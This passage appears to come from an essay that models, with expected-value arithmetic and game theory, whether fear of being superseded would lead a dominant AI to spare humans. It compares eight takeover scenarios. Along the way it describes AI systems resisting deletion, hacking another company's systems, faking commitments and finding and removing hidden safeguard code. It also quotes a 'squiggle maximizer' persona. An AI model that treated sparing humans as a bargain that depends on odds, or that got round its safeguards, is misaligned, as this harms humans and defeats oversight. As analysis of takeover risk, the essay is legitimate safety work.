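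Anthropic's promise to keep a model's weights doesn't depend on how the model behaves. It would apply even to a model that had treated people badly, so for storage the responsiveness d is zero. But the promise can reduce the loss L. Suppose a model cares only about running, and thinks storage gives it a 30 percent chance of running again one day. Its loss when Anthropic retires it is then 0.7 instead of 1. Storage does much less for a model with a goal in the outside world, such as making paperclips, because the model can't pursue that goal while it is stored.

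An unconditional promise may still be better for humans than a conditional one, because it gives a model that fears deletion less reason to resist, however it has behaved. If Anthropic preserved only well-behaved models, d would be higher, but a model could earn the reward by hiding its bad behaviour. A conditional promise would also have value only while humans could keep it. A model that expected a successor with other goals to take over from humans would gain little from their gratitude.

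### Exposure now, power later

Today's language models couldn't take humanity's property if they tried, so their restraint protects people from little. They can still do more limited harm. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) reports that OpenAI paused some of its training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Today's models already have a simpler selfish reason to avoid such attacks than fear of being superseded, since the humans they might harm can retrain them or switch them off.

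A model powerful enough to dispossess humans could also take away its developer's power to replace it. That would remove the main threat of being superseded just as the model's restraint began to matter. Rival models and any successor it built itself could still supersede it.

Suppose a model has taken that decision from its developer and now faces a 20 percent chance that a rival will supersede it and a separate 10 percent chance that it will lose control of its own successor. Its exposure, the chance that at least one of these happens, is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.28. If L is 0.8 and a good record would raise its chance of mercy by one percentage point, keeping the norm is worth 0.28 × 0.01 × 0.8, or about 0.0022 of what the model values. It would therefore have reason to spare humans if doing so meant giving up only a thousandth of what it values. If it could cut both risks to 2 percent, its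 exposure would be about 0.04 and the norm would be worth only about 0.0003.

With leads as short as they are now, a powerful model would still have rivals unless automated research let one developer pull far ahead. A model able to do such research might also be better at aligning its successors, so the risks from rivals and from its own successors could both fall as its power grew. Nobody knows how fast either would fall. Anthropic's figures show that models' share of the research can rise quickly, but not whether their control over other models' goals is improving as fast.

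The models that could be superseded today will not be the ones with the power to take over. If a present model did learn restraint because it feared being superseded, that restraint would have to survive several replacements before it protected anyone from a takeover. Developers decide how to train each new model, so the restraint would survive only if they trained for it and succeeded.

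## What the eight cases have in common and where they differ

An AI has no selfish reason to protect the weak if nothing outside its control will overtake it, or if whatever overtakes it will carry on its work. The eight cases meet these two conditions to different degrees.

| Case | Unipolar or multipolar? | Can the AI align or bind its successors? | What the case mainly changes | Does a selfish reason to protect the weak remain? |
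|---|---|---|---|---|
| A singleton | Unipolar | Yes, or it would not be a singleton | p falls to zero | No |
| An AI that improves itself in place | Either | Only if upgrades leave its goals alone | p falls if its goals survive; d becomes unclear if they don't | Mainly if it has rivals |
| An AI that proves its successor safe | Either | Yes, if the proof's assumptions are true | L falls | Only if c is tiny, many successors will follow or it has rivals |
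| AIs that fear their successors (Gans and Salib) | Either | No | p falls, because they build no successor | Little, because they can stop progress instead |
| Rivals that merge, as in *AI 2027* | Multipolar, then unipolar | Yes, including the joint successor | L falls, and p falls after the merger | A small one before the merger, none after it |
| Competing AIs under common law | Multipolar | Perhaps its own, but not its rivals' | p is near 1, and law may raise d | Yes, unless the AIs can safely exclude humans or a final agent is close |
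| A ruler of Earth with stronger powers elsewhere | Unipolar on Earth | It makes no difference to those powers | p rises slightly, and c becomes tiny | Perhaps, if those powers care how it treated humans |
| Today's language models | Multipolar | Not reliably, and developers decide | p is near 1, and d depends largely on humans | Yes, but the models have little power to restrain |

The singleton is the only case where the answer follows from a definition, so the dispute is about whether a real AI could meet that definition. If an AI improves itself in place and the upgrade goes wrong, there may be no earlier version left to be spared. Where an AI has a proof about its successor, the doubt is about the proof's assumptions. The AIs that Gans and Salib describe have good reason to fear a successor but little use for the norm of protecting the weak, because not building the successor is safer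 than hoping it will spare them.

The rivals in *AI 2027* are the only agents that end their exposure by agreement. Competition under common law suits the argument best, because p and L are both high and the law gives a stronger agent some reason to respond to an AI's conduct. For a ruler of Earth, the argument depends almost entirely on guesses about beings nobody has observed. *What can we say about the cosmic host* compares the study of superintelligence to astrobiology, which also has nothing to experiment on. Today's models, by contrast, are controlled by people who can read their records.

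### Two dangers at once

An AI with no rivals can still lose everything to a machine it built. Bostrom defines a singleton as able to stop internal threats too, so an AI that loses this way was never a singleton, though it might not find that out until the machine was running. When AIs compete, even one that passes on its goals perfectly will face ever stronger successors with its rivals' goals.

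If the two risks are independent, they give an AI this overall exposure p:

| | 2 percent risk from rivals | 80 percent risk from rivals |
|---|---|---|
| **2 percent risk from its own successor** | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| **50 percent risk from its own successor** | 0.51 | 0.90 |

Learning to control its successors cuts an AI's exposure from 0.51 to 0.04 if it has few rivals, but only from 0.90 to 0.80 if it has many. If L is 0.8 and keeping the norm means giving up a thousandth of what the AI values, then for an AI that has few rivals and can control its successors, the norm is worth keeping only if d is above about 0.03. For the other three combinations of rivals and control, a d of 0.003 is enough.

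The danger from rivals and the danger from successors also affect each other. An AI with rivals may have to build a successor before it knows how to align one, a risk that an AI without rivals can avoid by waiting. An AI that can align its successors can improve faster than one that has to hesitate, so it may leave its rivals behind. Safety from either danger therefore makes safety from the other easier to get, which weakens the obsolescence argument.

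Aligned successors also give an AI a stake in what happens after it has gone. Lagunoff and Matsui's *Organizations and Overlapping Generations Games* studies organisations in which each newcomer has the same preferences as the member it replaces. A line of aligned AIs is much like such an organisation. If an early member wrongs a rival line, the rival can retaliate against a later member, and the early member has reason to care because the later one is pursuing the same goals. Competing lines therefore have a reason to treat one another well while they remain roughly equal, but this doesn't help humans unless they can retaliate too.

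### An AI that doesn't know which case it is in

An AI may have to decide how to treat humans before it knows which of these cases it is in. Suppose it gives a 60 percent chance to permanent supremacy, 25 percent to being followed by successors that share its goals, and 15 percent to being superseded by an agent it doesn't control. It gives up c in all three cases. It gets nothing back under permanent supremacy, where p is zero, and almost nothing if its successors are aligned, where L is close to zero. Only the remaining 15 percent counts, so keeping the norm pays when

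**0.15 × d × 0.8 > 0.001**

which means that d has to exceed about 0.0083. It would be enough if a good record raised the AI's chance of mercy from 30 percent to 31, even though the AI is 85 percent sure that one of the two replies is correct. If the aligned successors were slightly off target and would lose it 8 percent of what it values, the threshold would fall a little further, to about 0.0071.

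The AI could drop the norm without knowing which reply is correct. It could be evenly split between permanent supremacy and loyal successors, as long as it was nearly certain that one or the other would hold. If the chance of an uncontrolled superseder were 1 percent instead of 15, d would have to exceed 0.125 for the AI to have a reason to keep the norm. If the chance were 0.1 percent, d would have to exceed 1.25, which is impossible. But if keeping the norm took only a millionth of what the AI values, a 0.1 percent chance would still give it a reason whenever d was above 0.00125. When protection takes this little, the two replies succeed only if the AI is nearly certain that one of them is correct.

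The AI may not stay uncertain, though. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (Miller, Häggström and colleagues, 2023) asks the AI to spare humans partly because it will know much more later and may then find a use for them. One reader, replying in the role of a "squiggle maximizer", a close relative of the paperclip maximizer, said it would probably keep humans in some form for now, but added, "Don't expect my current uncertainty to save you for long".

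This is a weakness in the calculation. If the AI's estimates are accurate and it can eventually learn which case it is in, it has an 85 percent chance of learning that it has nothing to fear. It would then have no selfish reason to keep protecting anyone.

### Why would a later agent care?

Even a low threshold for d can't be met if d is zero. But the AI can also be unsure whether a superseder would respond to its record, because d is an average over the different agents that might supersede it. Suppose the AI sees a 5 percent chance that its superseder would give agents with a good record a 20-point better chance of mercy, and expects every other kind of superseder to ignore its record. Then d is 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.01, which is above the 0.0083 that the AI needs. So the AI needs a plausible reason why a superseder might respond to its record, even if such a response is unlikely.

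Miller, Häggström and colleagues suggest that other AIs might regard killing humans as a breach of property rights, and so trust the killer less and be less willing to trade with it. The reader playing the AI asked why they would, which is a fair question because an agent strong enough to take what it wants may not need to trade. A superseder has a better reason to respond to the AI's conduct if it reasons as the AI does, if a lasting institution records that conduct, or if it fears being superseded itself.

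**Similar reasoning.** An exact copy of the AI, in the same position, would make the same choice. A similar machine might match the AI's choice only slightly more often than chance. If it matched 51 percent of the time, it would spare the AI with probability 0.51 if the AI kept the norm and 0.49 if it didn't, so d would be 0.02. But the AI's choice doesn't cause the other machine's, so an AI that counted only the effects of its own actions would put d at zero.

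This kind of response matters only between AIs that think alike but want different things, such as copies whose goals refer to themselves. Even then, a superseder can't be an exact copy, because it has to be stronger, perhaps by having more hardware or more training.

The link fails if that difference changes the decision. It probably would for a machine that knew that nothing would ever overtake it, unless the machine was updateless. Reading the superseder's code in advance might settle the matter, but Salib notes that this works only if the reader can understand the relevant parts.

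Economists have studied a human version of this problem. In a model by Paul Samuelson, people can support the previous generation, which can't repay them, in the hope that the next generation will support them. Good's Meta-Golden Rule has the same structure.

A lasting organisation can make such arrangements work. Cremer (1986), in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, argues that people with finite careers cooperate more inside an organisation that will go on forever than a model of a single encounter would predict. He also shows that it can be best to give the youngest workers the hardest tasks, possibly in part because they have the most years left in which others can reward them. The protective norm similarly puts the burden on the strongest AI, which is usually the newest and has its whole period of decline ahead of it.

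The arrangement depends heavily on what newcomers know. Bhaskar (1998), in *Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model*, found that even mild limits on information prevent agents who follow fixed rules from sustaining these transfers. To see how this can happen, suppose that each AI can see only the last two decisions about whether to spare a predecessor:

1. AI 5 sees what AI 3 and AI 4 did. AI 6 will see what AI 4 and AI 5 did, but not what AI 3 did.
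2. AI 6's response to AI 5 therefore can't depend on AI 3's conduct, so AI 5 has no reason to let that conduct affect its decision.
3. Every AI ignores the older of the two decisions it can see for the same reason. AI 6 will therefore consider only what AI 5 did.
4. AI 5 then has no reason to consider AI 4's conduct either, so it will treat AI 4 the same way whether AI 4's record is good or bad.
5. The same is true of every AI in the line. So d is zero, and none of them gains by sparing anyone.

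A longer memory only adds more steps. The exception is an AI that is exactly indifferent between sparing its predecessor and not sparing it, because it can then let the older record decide. Bhaskar found that agents who randomise their choices can sustain transfers even with little information, but small random differences in what each agent wants are enough to eliminate all transfers. Yoon (2001), in *An Anti-folk Theorem in Overlapping Generations Games with Limited Observability*, also found that cooperation fails in certain classes of games if newcomers can see only recent history.

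AIs could keep complete records for a very long time, so forgetting may not be their main problem. For records to protect an outdated AI, the AI that supersedes it must believe them and face consequences for ignoring them. An institution can no longer provide this protection once a single agent can rewrite the archive or overpower everyone who would enforce the rule. Even a perfect archive wouldn't help if everyone knew which AI would be last. The last AI would have no successor to fear and so no reason to follow the norm, which would remove the reason for the AI before it, and so on back to the first.

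Xu and Potters (2018) studied how people behave in organisations like these. Their experiment compared organisations that replaced one member at a time with organisations that replaced both at once. Where membership overlapped, newcomers responded to the organisation's history, but not enough to raise cooperation substantially. This is not as discouraging for the obsolescence argument as it sounds, because a small response may be all the AI needs. But the newcomers were joining someone they would work with, whereas a superseder may need nothing from the AI it overtakes.

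A superseder that keeps the norm because it fears a further superseder loses that reason if it learns that it is the final agent and that nobody can punish it. Even an agent that is afraid may have no reason to look at anyone's record. If it kept the norm by sparing everyone it overtook, an AI that had wiped out humanity would be as safe as one that had protected humanity, and d would be zero.

The AI therefore needs its superseders to follow a harsher rule, which spares agents that spared others and punishes those that didn't. A superseder would sometimes have to destroy an offender, and its own superseder would have to know that this was a punishment and not another offence. To check, it would need to know what the offender had done, and perhaps whether the offender's victim had deserved it. Fear of being superseded can sustain the norm only if the agents also have a long and trustworthy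 record of past conduct.

### Promises made before anyone has won

Humans need the norm most once an AI is supreme, when it has less reason to keep the norm than it did while it was vulnerable. The AI might solve this problem by committing itself early. In his paper on singletons, Bostrom imagines a state or small group that gains a decisive technological lead and takes enormous resources from everyone else. He observes that a singleton created beforehand could have led to a fairer distribution. An early commitment among AIs might also lead to a fairer distribution, because AIs that don't yet know which of them will win may accept terms that the winner would later refuse.

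Suppose an AI has a 90 percent chance of losing such a contest. Its rivals have promised to spare the weak if they win, but they will favour losers who made the same promise. Making the promise raises the AI's chance of mercy if it loses by five percentage points. With L at 0.8, the promise is worth 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.8, or 3.6 percent of everything the AI values, and keeping it takes 0.1 percent. But if the AI wins, it has nothing more to gain from the promise and would do better to break it.

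Its rivals will foresee this and give the promise less weight if they doubt that it will last. But if the extra mercy they offer is proportional to the chance that the promise would survive the AI's victory, the AI benefits from promising whenever that chance is above about 3 percent (0.001 ÷ 0.036). A promise with a 5 percent chance of lasting would therefore benefit the AI, but would almost certainly not protect the humans it was meant to protect. Self-interest gives the AI a reason to convince its rivals that the promise will last, but it gives the AI a reason to bind itself firmly only if they can tell whether it has done so.

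Whether a promise lasts depends on its place among the AI's goals. If an AI spares the weak only to avoid later mistreatment, it will stop once the danger has passed. It has a reason to continue after its victory only if it has made honouring its promises a final goal, as Bostrom suggested an agent might.

The roboticist J. Storrs Hall asked future AIs for something similar in a 2007 open letter, which Turchin quotes. Hall urged them not to discard the "clunky, preliminary, primitive consciences" that humans had given them, because a conscience would help them cooperate with other AIs. An AI that had defeated all the others would no longer have that reason to keep its conscience, and would keep it only if it had come to value having a conscience for its own sake.

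An outside enforcer can't hold a true singleton to its promise. Miller, Häggström and colleagues warn the AI that somebody may have hidden code inside it that will harm it if it turns against humans. The warning might deter a young AI, but one that fully understood its own program could find the code and remove it. Rivals can avoid the problem by building the promise into a joint successor before they give up their power, so the agent that becomes supreme never has a chance to refuse.

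Even a promise that began as a final goal could fail in several ways. An upgrade might change it by accident. Its wording might allow an exception, such as Chakrabarti's for overridingly strong reasons, or might forbid killing humans but not taking what they own. If the AI had promised only to spare the rivals that took part in the agreement, humans would have no protection. The AI might also have faked its commitment.

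The AI also has to make the promise while it is young, when it would have to give up the most to spare humans. Turchin considers AIs at this stage the most dangerous kind. A young AI could promise to start sparing humans only after it had won, but that would not protect anyone in its way before then.

The AI may also be unable to make a promise that survives its later upgrades, which takes much the same skill as aligning a successor. An AI that could align its successors would have little to fear from them and would need mercy only from rivals. Without that skill, it would have more to fear from them, but nobody could rely on its promise for long.
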